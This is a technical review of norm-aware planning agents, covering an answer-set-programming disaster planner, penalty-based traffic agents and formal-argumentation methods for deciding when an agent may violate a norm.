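This one removes any plan in which an action is in progress while its preconditions are false. Another constraint removes plans that achieve neither the hospital nor the camp. The remaining rules work out the consequences of each candidate. For example, when the agent finishes detecting a shock, the program adds the fact that there is a ban on building, along with its deadline. The ban carries over from one state to the next until the agent starts building, which the program records as a violation, or the deadline arrives, which it records as compliance. A final instruction tells the solver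 to maximise utility. (As printed, that part of the program has a bug. Current solvers add up distinct values only, so two goals worth 10 each would contribute 10 instead of 20. The earthquake example is unaffected because its two goals have different values.)

The 2017 paper proves that the translation is sound, meaning every answer set encodes a plan that meets the definition, and complete, meaning every such plan appears as an answer set. The solver therefore never returns a plan containing an action whose preconditions fail, and the best plan is always among the answer sets.

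Both theorems concern whether the program matches the formal model, and they hold only up to the maximum plan length, which the programmer currently sets by trial and error. With a limit of 12 instead of 13, the camp would be out of reach, and the solver would correctly report that the best plan is worth 25. The theorems also don't establish whether 5 is a sensible penalty for building too soon after a shock.

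### Two earlier approaches

*Acting on Norm Constrained Plans*, an earlier paper by Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2011), describes an agent that starts from a finished plan and decides how to carry it out. The plan is a tree in which some steps require all of their branches and others only one. To set up a refugee camp, for instance, the agent has to gather intelligence about a site, clear it, and build the camp and the roads, but it can either clear the site itself or pay another organisation to do so.

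The norms in this system restrict how the agent performs an action. An obligation attached to clearing might specify where it must happen, by coordinates, but it doesn't oblige anyone to clear anything. At each step, the agent considers every subset of the applicable norms that it could obey together and looks for the combination of steps and norms with the highest utility. The number of subsets doubles with each additional norm, so the search takes exponential time in the worst case.

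Oren and colleagues tested the agent in a grid world with bombs. It gains 10 for blowing up a bomb and 5 for picking one up. It loses 100 for an explosion within one tile of itself and 1 for stepping onto a dangerous bomb. When dangerous bombs surround it, a fully compliant agent stays where it is. The norm-aware agent steps onto one of the bombs, losing 1, and blows up the bomb on the opposite side, now two tiles away, gaining 10.

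On randomly generated maps, the planner did only slightly better than the fully compliant agent, and both took about 13 seconds to choose an action. The gain was small mostly because of the test, since the two agents behave differently only when trapped in this way. The more basic limitation is that the planner can't add an action missing from its tree.

The planner in Panagiotidi's *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents* (2014) does generate plans from scratch. Its norms come into force and expire when certain facts become true, so they don't need an action to trigger them, and the planner updates each norm's status after every action. In her example, a courier has to deliver two pizzas in Barcelona without driving the wrong way down a street, speeding or arriving late. Each traffic violation brings a fine of 30, and a late delivery brings 10 penalty points.

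The planner minimises a weighted sum of time, fines and points, and the weights determine which norm the courier violates. If time is short and the courier particularly wants to avoid fines, he delivers late. If time matters most to him, he speeds, and in one experiment he also drives the wrong way down a street as a short cut.

Some of these runs took up to five minutes, and some never finished. A later version, built on a different planner, was faster and also allowed a violation to activate a further norm that repairs it. Krzisch and Meneguzzi's *Planning in a Normative System* explains that even this approach suits only small problems, because the compliance check goes through every combination of facts that a norm might apply to, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. The speeding courier in Panagiotidi's thesis shows that her planners can return non-compliant plans, although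 the paper says they return only compliant ones.

The 2017 paper contrasts its own approach, which evaluates whole plans, with Panagiotidi's, which evaluates them step by step. The contrast seems overstated, because her planner also looks for the plan with the best overall value, and the ASP program also records violations state by state. A more important difference is that the courier has to make both deliveries, whatever violations that requires, while the disaster agent can drop the camp if the penalties for the violations are too high. The disaster planner also handles actions that overlap in time. It isn't clear whether the disaster planner is any faster, because the paper calls the program a proof of concept and reports no running times.

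### Goals and duties on one scale

The utility formula subtracts the cost of a violation from the value of a goal, which assumes that both are amounts of the same thing. This assumption is useful in practice because the agent has to choose, and a common scale lets it compare any two plans, however many goals and norms they involve. The assumption is uncontroversial when the cost is a fine, since a commuter can sensibly weigh the price of a ticket against the risk of a penalty.

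A designer can also make a norm nearly absolute by setting a high enough penalty for violating it. In the earthquake scenario, the two goals are worth 43 together, so if the penalty is 44, no plan that violates the norm can beat a plan without violations. The agent still violates the norm if every plan does. Doing nothing achieves no goal and therefore isn't a plan, so this agent, like Meneguzzi and colleagues' agent, acts even if every utility is negative.

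Panagiotidi objects that handling deviations through a single utility function is rather inflexible. She doesn't develop the point, and her own courier adds up time, fines and penalty points. But an example from an earlier version of the disaster model gives the objection more substance. Shams, De Vos and colleagues, in *Implementation of Normative Practical Reasoning with Durative Actions*, describe an employee with three goals: to earn a certificate by taking a test, to finish some marking at the office, and to go on strike. If the company pays the test fee, the employee has to attend a meeting straight afterwards, and missing it costs 4. The strike rules out both the office and the meeting. The paper tries two sets of values:

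| Value of certificate, marking, strike | Strike and miss the meeting | Do the marking and attend |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 3, 9 | 8 + 9 − 4 = 13 | 8 + 3 = 11 |
| 5, 7, 7 | 5 + 7 − 4 = 8 | 5 + 7 = 12 |

With the first set of values, the employee goes on strike and misses the meeting, and with the second, the employee attends. Only the employee's wishes differ between the two rows; the duty and the penalty for violating it are the same. People respond to parking fines this way, but it's an odd way to treat a promise. If the employee had promised to attend in return for the fee, a stronger wish to be elsewhere would not normally be a reason to break the promise.

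The objection is weaker in the earthquake scenario, because the hospital and the camp help other people, and on Ross's view a duty to help can outweigh another duty. But the formula cannot distinguish a goal of this kind from a mere wish, because it represents both only as a number v.

Prices also depend on one another. Suppose the agent first tests the water and finds poison. To comply with the obligation, it has to start shutting off the water by time 2, but the medicine can't arrive before time 4, so compliance means losing the hospital. Shutting off the water therefore costs 25, compared with 10 for leaving it on, so the agent leaves it on and opens the hospital with poisoned water.

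A designer who notices this can raise the penalty for the violation above 25. But if someone later adds another goal that needs water, or decides that the hospital is worth 40, the problem may return. To set the penalty for this one violation, the designer has to know every goal that could compete with the obligation. Alechina and colleagues avoided this calculation by only ranking goals and sanctions.

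The total is also a poor explanation. If a member of the emergency team asks why the agent built the shelter so soon after a shock, the answer "33 is more than 25" is correct but probably unhelpful. In a related paper, Shams, De Vos and colleagues derive arguments from the goals and norms of the best plan, so the agent can justify its choice in a dialogue.

### Other simplifying assumptions

Like classical planning, the model has a single agent. The 2017 paper suggests that a designer could turn interactions with other agents into norms but leaves this for later.

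The model also keeps the classical assumption that every action has only one possible outcome, which is poorly suited to actions meant to gather information. Testing the water, for example, always reveals poison. A test can therefore never show that the water is safe and can only create an obligation, so the agent has no reason to carry one out.

Only the agent's own actions can trigger norms. The shelter prohibition applies once the agent detects a shock, so the agent can avoid the prohibition by not checking for one. The hospital robot's corridor rule doesn't fit this format, because the rest hour begins without the robot doing anything. The paper's own example of a duty to open a dam while the river is above a certain level doesn't fit either. Shams and her co-authors expect that they could extend the model to norms about states.

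Goals, by contrast, are too easy to achieve. The earlier version of the model listed which goals conflict and banned plans that achieve both. The 2017 version drops the list, so an agent can achieve contradictory goals at different times. Under the new definitions, the employee can join the union, count as being on strike for one time unit, and then drive to the office, finish the marking, attend the meeting and take the test. With the first set of values, this plan is worth 20 and violates nothing, although nobody would call it a strike. Finding such plans is an advantage when a conflict is only a matter of scheduling, as real conflicts sometimes are.

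The utility comparison covers all possible plans. In the earthquake program, the agent can start any one of seven actions, or none, at each of 13 time steps. This gives 8¹³ (about 550 billion) combinations before the constraints remove most of them. Larger problems will still be hard, even though a solver doesn't have to examine the combinations one at a time.

Krzisch and Meneguzzi use a search that always extends the partial plan with the lowest score. It adds a penalty to a plan's score as soon as a violation is beyond repair. If the agent could still fulfil an obligation, the search adds the penalty only when the plan reaches the goal, then puts the plan back in the queue in case another ends up with a lower score. The search therefore finds the plan with the lowest score without completing all the others, although every plan has to reach the same fixed goal.

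Finally, the program doesn't yet let the agent change its plan. In the proposed architecture, an agent whose plan is interrupted would plan again from the current state. As the model stands, this could drop obligations triggered before the interruption, because a norm applies to a plan only if the plan contains its trigger action. For example, if the agent detected poison just before the interruption, its new plan would carry no obligation to stop the water.

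## Ranking violations by penalty points: the traffic-norms agent

In the disaster planner, only the agent's own actions can bring a norm into force. In the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL), which Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo designed in 2008, norms depend on facts about the current state instead. The hospital's corridor rule is therefore easy to write:

¬permitted(enter(corridor)) if rest-hour

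An agent that must replan partway through a plan also keeps its duties, as long as the facts they depend on still hold. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) attaches penalty points to such norms so that a simulated self-driving car can choose which traffic rules to break in an emergency.

### Norms and their exceptions

A set of norms in AOPL is called a policy, and it can contain four kinds:

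| Kind | Form |
|---|---|
| Permission | permitted(e) if cond |
| Prohibition | ¬permitted(e) if cond |
| Obligation | obl(h) if cond |
| Dispensation | ¬obl(h) if cond |

Here e is an action, and h is either an action or its negation, so obl(¬e) is a duty to refrain from e. A norm in one of these forms is strict, meaning it has no exceptions. Adding "normally" makes it defeasible. A defeasible norm gives way to a conflicting strict norm whose condition is true, and to a conflicting defeasible norm that the policy's author has marked as preferred.

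Inclezan (2023), in *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies*, uses an example from Gelfond and Lobo. Military officers may not command a mission that they authorised themselves, but colonels may:

- d₁: normally ¬permitted(command(C, M)) if authorised(C, M)
- d₂: normally permitted(command(C, M)) if colonel(C)
- prefer(d₂, d₁)

A colonel who authorises a mission and then commands it violates nothing, because the preference disables d₁, but a captain who does the same violates d₁. AOPL therefore distinguishes exceptions from violations, as was needed in the example of the white fence by the cliff. Without the preference, the policy would be ambiguous, because its ASP translation would have two answer sets, one permitting the colonel to command and one forbidding it.

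An agent can violate a strict norm and take the penalty, which it cannot do with a hard norm. Strictness only affects whether the norm is in force.

An obligation can still conflict with a prohibition. Inclezan adds a norm that officers must command a mission if a superior orders them to, so a captain may be obliged to do what d₁ forbids. AOPL itself allows both conclusions. In *APIA* (2021), an earlier agent architecture by Meyer and Inclezan, such a conflict makes the whole policy inconsistent. Inclezan's later program instead shows the two conflicting norms to the policy's author, who is left to revise them. If both norms carried penalties, the captain would incur one either way and could pick the smaller.

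### Safe, Normal and Risky agents

Before there were penalties, Charles Harders and Daniela Inclezan (2023) gave AOPL agents three behaviour modes. Their planner sorts actions into those that the policy explicitly permits, those that it forbids, and "underspecified" ones that it does neither permit nor forbid. The modes differ in what they optimise first:

| Mode | First priority | Second priority | Violations |
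|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Largest share of explicitly permitted actions | Shortest plan | Never |
| Normal | Shortest plan | Largest share of explicitly permitted actions | Never |
| Risky | Shortest plan | None | Ignored |

A human controller sets the mode. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) tests the modes on a mining robot that has to collect gold, silver and iron in that order. The Safe robot must keep to low-risk squares, while the Normal robot may also cross medium-risk ones. In the main example, the Safe plan takes 14 steps and the Normal plan takes 12. The Risky plan takes 7 because the robot ignores both the risk and the prescribed order. The controller can change the mode partway through. The robot then makes a new plan from that point, and the new mode does not apply to its earlier actions.

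Maximising a percentage can make an agent take unnecessary steps. In tests by Inclezan, Harders and Tummala, in *A Framework for Defining Behavior Modes in Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, an agent much like the Safe one took ten steps to reach a room four steps away. It took a detour to unlock a door, because the policy explicitly permits unlocking doors and the detour raised its percentage.

The Risky mode has a more serious problem. Tummala and Inclezan describe a car that has to get from location 6 to location 1 in a small grid of streets. It has at least three plans, each with four steps:

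1. Drive past pedestrians who are crossing the street, and perhaps through a red light.
2. Enter a street marked "Do not enter", then drive at 65 mph where the limit is 45.
3. Take the same route as in plan 2, but keep to 45 mph on the last stretch.

Plan 3 is better than plan 2 because it avoids one of plan 2's violations. But the Risky mode ranks plans only by their number of steps, so it may return any of the three.

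### Adding penalties

To separate such plans, Tummala and Inclezan give every norm a label r and add statements of the form

penalty(r, p) if cond,

where p is the number of points for violating r. They start with a scale from 1 to 3. On roads with a limit below 55 mph, driving more than 5 mph too fast costs 1 point, rising to 2 points at 10 mph over the limit and 3 points at 20. Rolling through a stop sign costs 2. Entering a closed street, running a red light, failing to stop for pedestrians and moving while a school bus is stopped each cost 3.

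At every step, the program works out which norms are in force. It adds a norm's points to the plan's total in three cases:

- The norm doesn't permit an action, and the plan contains that action at this step.
- The norm obliges the agent to perform an action, and the plan doesn't contain it at this step.
- The norm obliges the agent to refrain from an action, and the plan contains it at this step.

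The total includes a separate penalty for each norm violated at each step, even when the penalties are equal. An action that violates two norms incurs both penalties, whereas Harders and Inclezan's planner would count it as one non-compliant action.

If the rest of the driving is legal, plan 2 now incurs 6 penalty points and plan 3 incurs 3. Plan 1 incurs 6 if the light is red but only 3 if it is green, so with a green light, driving through a group of pedestrians ranks the same as entering a closed street.

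The second case also has no deadline. An agent must do its duty at the step when the duty applies, or it incurs the penalty then and again at each later step while the duty remains in force. Violating a norm that has no penalty statement adds no penalty points. The 2025 version has no default penalty for unlisted cases and no maximum total after which the agent is switched off, though Tummala (2023) raised both possibilities in an early sketch of the project, *Penalization Framework For Autonomous Agents Using Answer Set Programming*.

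### The drive from location 6 to location 10

The planner also adds up time. Driving between two neighbouring locations takes 5 units at more than 55 mph, 10 units at 36 to 55 mph and 15 units at 35 mph or less, whatever the distance. Stopping takes 2 units.

In one example, the car has to drive from location 6 to location 10. There is a "Do not enter" sign at location 8, and a school bus will be standing between locations 14 and 13 at step 3. In an emergency, the car takes this route:

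| Step | Drive | Speed | Limit | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 to 8 | 45 | 15 | 10 | 3 for speeding, 3 for the sign |
| 1 | 8 to 7 | 85 | 45 | 5 | 3 for speeding |
| 2 | 7 to 9 | 45 | 15 | 10 | 3 for speeding |
| 3 | 9 to 10 | 85 | 25 | 5 | 3 for speeding |
| Total | | | | 30 | 15 |

When there is no emergency, the car goes around through locations 11, 12 and 14, stops there for the bus, and continues through 13 to 10. This takes 15 + 5 + 15 + 2 + 15 + 15 = 67 units and incurs no penalty points.

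(By the printed rules, the emergency plan isn't the fastest. At 85 mph on the two stretches with a limit of 15, the car would need only 20 units in all, and the penalty would still be 15. Perhaps the program limits the speed on those roads, but the paper doesn't mention it.)

The two modes minimise the same two totals, time and penalty points, in opposite order of priority. An ASP programmer can give each quantity to be minimised a priority level, and the solver uses a lower level only to choose among plans that tie on the higher one. In an emergency, time is at level 2 and points are at level 1. Otherwise the levels are reversed.

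Such an ordering is called lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A plan with 30 units and 15 points therefore ranks above one with 31 units and no points, and would still do so with 1,500 points. Without an emergency, the car would take a detour of any length to avoid a single point.

Both modes can miss a sensible compromise. Suppose the car takes the emergency route but keeps to the speed limits. It then needs 15 + 10 + 15 + 15 = 55 units of time and incurs only the 3 points for the sign. This plan is too slow for the emergency mode and not compliant enough for the other mode. Tummala and Inclezan suggest a further mode, in which the agent minimises points subject to a time limit and so could find this plan. With a limit of 60 units, the car would choose it or another plan that incurs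 at most 3 points.

A designer could instead put time and points on one scale, as the disaster planner does with goals and violations. If a point is worth w units of time, the three plans total 30 + 15w, 55 + 3w and 67, and the lowest total is best. The fast plan is best if w is below about 2.1, the compromise if w is between about 2.1 and 4, and the compliant plan if w is above 4. But someone then has to decide how much time a penalty point is worth. The lexicographic modes don't need this figure, because they let any difference in the quantity they rank first outweigh every difference in the other.

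### A hard constraint to protect people

In the emergency mode as described so far, the car would drive through pedestrians to save the 2 units of time that stopping takes. A larger penalty could prevent this in the disaster planner, but not here, because the emergency mode puts saving time ahead of avoiding any number of penalty points.

Tummala and Inclezan therefore raise the penalty for violating the pedestrian and school bus norms to a number such as 50, label it a high penalty, and add a constraint that removes every plan containing a high penalty. This makes the two norms hard constraints, and the number is used only to identify them.

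One test scenario shows the effect. The car has to get from location 6 to location 4 in an emergency, and pedestrians will be crossing at location 5 when it arrives. Harders and Inclezan's Risky agent drives to the crossing at 65 mph and carries on at 15 mph without stopping. The new agent drives to the crossing at 85 mph, stops, and carries on at 45 mph. Its plan has an extra step but takes 17 units instead of 20.

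The new agent is safer at the crossing, but it approaches at 85 mph on a road with a limit of 25. Driving at 65 mph would take the same 5 units and incur the same penalty, because the penalty for speeding stops rising at 20 mph over the limit. The constraint protects pedestrians only from a car that fails to stop, and speeding remains an ordinary violation even where it endangers the same people.

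Like other hard norms, the constraint leaves the agent without a plan if every plan violates it. An example of such a dilemma is the trolley problem, Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson's thought experiment in which someone will die whatever the agent does. Tummala and Inclezan mention this problem and suggest handling such cases by replacing the constraint with an instruction to minimise high penalties at priority level 3, above both time and ordinary points. The agent would then accept one high-penalty violation to avoid two. However, it would count violations rather than victims, so failing to stop for one pedestrian would be as bad as failing to stop for ten at the same crossing.

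### Tests against the older planner

Tummala and Inclezan compared their planner with Harders and Inclezan's on 14 scenarios in a building and 13 in traffic. In the building, an agent has to reach a particular one of nine rooms, some of which are on fire or contaminated. Its norms include using a key before a badge, using the badge no more than three times, and keeping out of burning rooms unless it has protective equipment. The table gives the range of average run times in seconds, over both modes of each planner (Normal and Risky for the older one):

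| Scenarios | New planner | New planner, revised | Older planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 in the building | 0.2–0.4 | Not reported | 2.3–3.4 |
| Traffic 1–10, six speeds | 3.6–5.5 | 2.6–3.4 | 0.6–1.8 |
| Traffic 11–13, eleven speeds | 12.6–18.6 | 4.5–6.0 | 0.6–1.2 |

In the building, the new planner was roughly ten times as fast as the older one, and their plans had the same number of steps in every scenario. Tummala and Inclezan think the older planner is slow because it has to calculate percentages.

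In traffic, the new planner was much slower, since it has to find a good speed for every stretch of road as well as a route. On the first ten scenarios, the average run time without an emergency was 4.2 seconds with six possible speeds, 5.1 with seven and 9.0 with eight. In emergency mode the average rose slightly more, from 4.3 to 9.8 seconds, although the paper describes this mode as less sensitive to the number of speeds.

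The revised version saves time by ignoring norms about actions that the agent can't perform at that step. This also seems to correct an error in the original program, which, as printed, would penalise a car for not stopping at a pedestrian crossing elsewhere in town.

The older planner finds plans quickly in the traffic scenarios partly because it ignores driving speed. It measures a plan by its number of steps, and driving a stretch of road is one step at any speed, so its Normal agent sometimes drives at 5 mph where the limit is 25. The new agent drives close to the limit when there is no emergency. In six of the traffic scenarios, its emergency plan has more steps than the Risky agent's because it stops for pedestrians and school buses.

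These are real improvements, although the comparison favours the new planner because it minimises time and points, which the older one was not designed to do. It is also puzzling that, in the last traffic scenario, the Normal agent needs nine steps to comply with every norm while the new non-emergency agent needs six. If a compliant plan exists, the new agent's six-step plan must also be free of penalties, so the Normal agent should have found it. Presumably the two programs don't encode exactly the same problem.

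### What the planner takes for granted

Tummala and Inclezan expect domain experts and ethicists to set the penalties together, and use the three-point scale only as an illustration. The choice of penalties matters even within one priority level because points add up, so three minor speeding violations carry the same total penalty as running a red light.

They also assume that the policy is unambiguous, meaning that it always determines which norms are in force. In their view, an ambiguous policy usually reflects a mistake by its author. The assumption is reasonable for a short list of traffic rules, but it means the planner can't resolve a conflict between two defeasible norms that nobody has ranked.

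The model has only one agent, so no other driver reacts to a car doing 85 mph through a town, and only the penalty points represent the danger. The planner is also given the school bus's position at step 3 before the car leaves. Actions take different amounts of time, but each occupies exactly one step, so driving faster never gets the car past a crossing before the pedestrians arrive.

### Explaining a choice by its alternatives

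Each penalty is labeled with a norm, so the program can report which norms a plan violates and when. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) uses this to answer questions about a schedule for hospital nurses. Ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3 penalty points, and understaffing a shift adds 5 points plus one more for each missing nurse.

Suppose a user asks why Zelda has 3 February off. The program forbids that day off, computes a new schedule and looks at the penalties. The new schedule violates the norm that Zelda's days off should start on a Saturday, so the program gives that as the reason.

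A second question, why Howard doesn't have the day shift on 8 February, was harder. The solver couldn't finish its search, so the program stopped it and used the latest schedule found, in which another nurse, Yanni, loses her preferred shift. The resulting explanation is that every possible schedule with Howard on that shift would violate some norm, but an unfinished search can't establish this.

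Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. Nine understood each explanation at first reading, but five wanted more information about Howard's. The explanations also cite a norm without justifying its penalty, so the program could not tell a nurse why her preference counts for 3 points when understaffing a shift by one nurse counts for 6.

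## Justifying a violation by formal argumentation

Penalties let an agent choose which norm to violate, but they don't give anyone a reason to accept the choice. Formal argumentation can justify it. The agent may violate a norm if another argument, such as one for a goal the norm prevents, defeats the argument for complying. The designer then has to decide when one argument defeats another, a decision that matters even without planning.

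### The Order Puzzle

Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, show this with a puzzle from deontic logic. Corporal O'Reilly has standing orders for the winter from three officers:

- The Captain (priority 1) orders him to turn the heating on.
- The Major (priority 2) orders him to keep the window closed.
- The Colonel (priority 3, the highest) orders him to open the window whenever the heating is on.

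He can't obey all three. Liao and colleagues compare three procedures for working out what he ought to do.

Greedy repeatedly applies the highest-ranking order whose condition is true, as long as the result doesn't contradict anything derived so far. At first, only the Captain's and the Major's orders apply. The Major outranks the Captain, so Greedy first derives that the window should be closed and then that the heating should be on. The Colonel's order now applies too, but Greedy can't use it because it contradicts the Major's order, which Greedy has already applied.

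Reduction starts from a guess at the final set of obligations. It takes every order that would apply if the guess were right, drops the conditions, and runs Greedy on the result. If Greedy returns the same set, Reduction accepts the guess. Suppose the guess is that the heating should be on and the window open. All three orders then apply, Greedy applies the Colonel's first, and it returns the guessed set. The guess that the heating should be on and the window closed fails, because Greedy again returns an open window.

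Optimization goes through the orders from highest to lowest and keeps each one that doesn't lead to a contradiction with those already kept. It keeps the Colonel's and the Major's. Adding the Captain's would require the window to be both open and closed, so it drops that order, and the only obligation left is to keep the window closed.

| Procedure | Obligations | Order violated |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Heating on, window closed | The Colonel's |
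| Reduction | Heating on, window open | The Major's |
| Optimization | Window closed | The Captain's, if he leaves the heating off |

The same ranking therefore leads to three different violations. The puzzle has the same structure as the party example, with the heating in place of drinking and a closed window in place of driving. Liao and colleagues prove that whenever no two norms have the same rank, Greedy gives the same results as comparing arguments by their weakest norm, and Reduction gives the same results as comparing them by their last norm. Optimization finds the option that both comparisons missed at the party, staying sober and driving.

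To reproduce Optimization with arguments, Liao and colleagues have to add defeats. When arguments are compared by their weakest norms, the Major's argument for closing the window defeats the argument "heating on, therefore window open", whose weakest norm is the Captain's. They let the Major's argument also defeat the shorter argument for turning the heating on, because that argument depends on the Captain's norm too.

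These results don't hold for norms that tie. In one of the paper's examples with ties, Greedy finds two possible sets of obligations and the weakest-norm comparison finds three. Reduction can also confirm several guesses, or none. Liao and colleagues think the choice of procedure depends on the application, and don't claim that any one is right. For a planning agent, Optimization looks the most sensible in the corporal's example because it gives up only the least important order, but it needs a lot of computation for large sets of norms, while Greedy needs little. None of the three covers whether the corporal can reach the window, or what else he would have to do on the way.

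### Arguments about every course of action

Oren's *Argument Schemes for Normative Practical Reasoning* applies argumentation to actions. An argument scheme is a template for building arguments, with critical questions that each describe a way to attack an argument built from it. Oren's model contains every course of action that a group of agents could take together. The first scheme produces an argument for each course of action, and these arguments all attack one another because the group can follow only one.

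Further schemes supply preferences between courses of action, on the grounds that one achieves a goal the other misses or avoids a violation the other commits. In this system, a preference is itself an argument that cancels the worse option's attack on the better one. Other arguments can then challenge the preference, for instance by citing a permission that excuses the violation.

In Oren's example, a woman can either visit her sick mother in hospital or go to work, and her boss can either fire her or not. She wants to make the visit and to keep her job. The boss wants the work done, and has an obligation not to fire her but a permission to do so if she stays away. These preferences leave several options open. Once the visit takes priority, the only option left is that she visits her mother and keeps her job. (Oren ranks the visit above keeping the job. But she could also keep her job by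 going to work, so the ranking that settles the matter is the visit above the work.)

Oren calls this result odd. It arises because the permission removes the boss's reason not to fire her without adding a reason to fire her. If the boss also has the goal that she keeps her job only if the work gets done, she loses her job by making the visit.

Unlike the disaster planner's norms, the model can express obligations that are triggered by a violation, because it records each violation as a fact. But the number of arguments can grow exponentially with the size of the model, and Oren considers the method practical only for small models. The explanations also depend on comparing courses of action, so a user who wants to know why one of them misses a goal would have to look through the others and notice that the goal is never achieved together with a particular other goal or with compliance.

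### A separate framework for each plan

Oren later worked with the designers of the disaster planner on *Argumentation-based Reasoning about Plans, Maintenance Goals and Norms* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2019), which builds arguments only after a planner has produced the plans. Norms no longer have costs. Each goal must now hold throughout a specified period, so an employee can no longer count as being on strike after a single time unit.

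Every plan gets its own argumentation framework with the following arguments:

- one for the plan, which is that the agent should carry it out because of the goals it achieves and the norms it complies with;
- one for each feasible goal, meaning a goal that at least one plan achieves, which is that the agent should achieve it;
- one for each norm that the plan activates, which is that the agent should comply with it.

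Five critical questions determine the attacks:

| Critical question | Attack if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| CQ1: Does the plan miss this goal? | The goal attacks the plan |
| CQ2: Does the plan violate this norm? | The norm attacks the plan |
| CQ3: Do these two goals conflict? | Each attacks the other |
| CQ4: Do this goal and this norm conflict? | Each attacks the other |
| CQ5: Do these two norms conflict? | Each attacks the other |

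Whether goals, obligations and prohibitions conflict often depends on timing. A goal conflicts with an obligation if the required action would undo something the goal needs and the agent can comply only by finishing that action during the goal's period. A goal conflicts with a prohibition if the forbidden action would produce something the goal needs and could end during the goal's period. An obligation conflicts with a prohibition if the prohibition covers the whole time the agent has to fulfil the obligation. Two obligations conflict if their actions can't overlap and one keeps the agent busy for the whole time in which it could start the other.

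The agent may prefer some goals and norms to others and leave the rest unranked. These preferences determine which attacks between goals and norms succeed as defeats, but attacks on the plan always succeed. The agent then labels the arguments using Caminada's rules. Each preferred extension corresponds to a preferred labelling, and a plan is justified if its argument is labelled "in" in at least one of these labellings.

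### When a goal justifies a violation

For example, in a reduced version of the earthquake scenario, the only goal is to run the hospital, now from time 5 to time 8, and the only norm is the obligation to stop contaminated water within 2 time units. Under the plan, the agent fetches the medicine, tests the water, finds it contaminated at time 6, and leaves it on.

To comply, the agent would have to start shutting off the water at time 6 or 7. The supply would then stop at 7 or 8, while the hospital still needs it, so the goal and the norm conflict. The framework has three arguments: H for running the hospital, W for stopping the water, and P for the plan. H and W attack each other, and W also attacks P because the plan violates the norm.

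| Case | H | W | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent prefers the goal | In | Out | In |
| The agent prefers the norm | Out | In | Out |
| No preference, first labelling | In | Out | In |
| No preference, second labelling | Out | In | Out |
| No conflict | In | In | Out |

If the agent prefers the goal, H defeats W and W's attack on H fails. No accepted argument then attacks P, so the plan is justified. If the agent prefers the norm, W defeats both H and P.

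Without a preference, both attacks succeed and there are two preferred labellings. One of them labels the plan "in", which is enough to justify it. Shams and colleagues follow the usual view that reasoning about action should keep both options open when a conflict can't be resolved. A more cautious agent that relied on the grounded extension would have no plan to follow, because that extension would be empty here.

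In the last row, the agent tests the water three units later and so learns of the contamination at time 9. It could now shut off the water at 10 or 11, when the hospital no longer has to run, but the plan still leaves the water on. H and W no longer attack each other, and W has no other attackers, so W is in and the plan is out. How strongly the agent prefers the hospital to the norm makes no difference, because it could have complied and still run the hospital when required.

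### How this differs from adding up costs

In the disaster planner, a needless violation only lowers a plan's score. With a value of 25 for the hospital and a penalty of 10 for the violation, the plan in the last row would still score 15. The planner would normally choose another plan, since one that shuts off the water at the end scores 25. But it treats the two violations in the table the same way, while the argumentation method accepts one and rejects the other.

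The number of violations also doesn't matter at this stage. In the argumentation framework, a preferred goal defeats each conflicting norm separately, so it can justify three violations as easily as one. With penalties of 10 points each, three violations would outweigh the hospital goal. The designer doesn't have to set penalties in the argumentation framework, but also can't specify that a goal justifies one violation but not three.

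A more serious difference comes from the definition of conflict, which covers only the direct effects of the required or forbidden action. Suppose a designer fits the hospital robot's two rules into this format. Entering the corridor puts the robot in the corridor, which is not part of the goal of having the dose on the ward, so by the definition the goal doesn't conflict with the corridor rule. It doesn't conflict with the kitchen rule either. Nothing defeats the argument for either rule, so the method rejects both routes and leaves the robot without a justified plan, even if it ranks delivering the dose far above either rule. A planner that adds up penalties would have picked the less serious violation. Shams and colleagues leave conflicts that arise from the effects of a whole plan to future work.

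### Choosing among justified plans

Several plans may be justified, and the agent then compares them by goals first. To compare two sets of goals, it uses the democratic ordering. Set S₁ is at least as good as S₂ if

for every β in S₂ \ S₁ there is an α in S₁ \ S₂ such that α ≻ β,

where ≻ means "strictly preferred to". In other words, for each goal that only the second plan achieves, the first plan must achieve a more important one that the second misses. If two plans tie on goals, the agent compares their violations in the same way: the better plan is the one for which every violation of its own is matched by a more serious violation in the other. A single serious violation can therefore outweigh any number of lesser ones.

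If the ordering can't compare some plans because the preferences are incomplete, the agent counts instead. It chooses the plan that achieves the most goals or, if these are equal, the one with the fewest violations. By the printed definition, one gap in the preferences switches every comparison of that kind to counting. Suppose two justified plans achieve the same goals. The first blocks a fire exit, while the second leaves a light on and a door unlocked, and the agent ranks the fire exit rule above the other two. The second plan is better by the democratic ordering. Now add a third plan, which violates a dress code that the agent has never ranked. The violations of all three plans are no longer fully ordered, so the agent counts and prefers the first plan to the second because it has fewer violations. The third plan has this effect even if it isn't justified, because the definition refers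 to all plans.

Shams and colleagues apply the method to four plans for the full earthquake scenario, with an extra norm that forbids stopping the water soon after building a shelter. They report that the best plan achieves both goals and violates only this norm. If the agent ranks the norm above the hospital goal, the best plan is instead one that achieves only the survivors' camp goal and violates nothing. They reject the fourth plan because it violates the obligation to stop the water when nothing conflicts with that obligation.

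(Parts of this example don't follow from the paper's definitions. It treats a ban on stopping the water as an obstacle to the hospital, which needs the water. By the definitions, the first plan is the only justified one of the four with either set of preferences, because its duty to stop the contaminated water conflicts with the ban on doing so.)

### Does argumentation change the choice?

Shams and colleagues prove that a plan's argument is in exactly when the arguments for all the goals it misses and all the norms it violates are out. They also prove that the arguments for the goals it achieves and the norms it complies with are then in, and that no argument is undecided. If no plan can satisfy both sides of a conflict in the model, these results reduce the procedure to a check that doesn't require building an argumentation framework. The plan is justified if, for every goal it misses and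 every norm it violates, it satisfies a conflicting goal or norm that isn't less preferred.

The check affects the choice because it is the only stage at which a norm can outweigh a goal. The later comparison of plans puts goals first. In the second row of the table, the agent ranks stopping the water above running the hospital. Without the check, it would still open the hospital with contaminated water, because that plan achieves one more goal.

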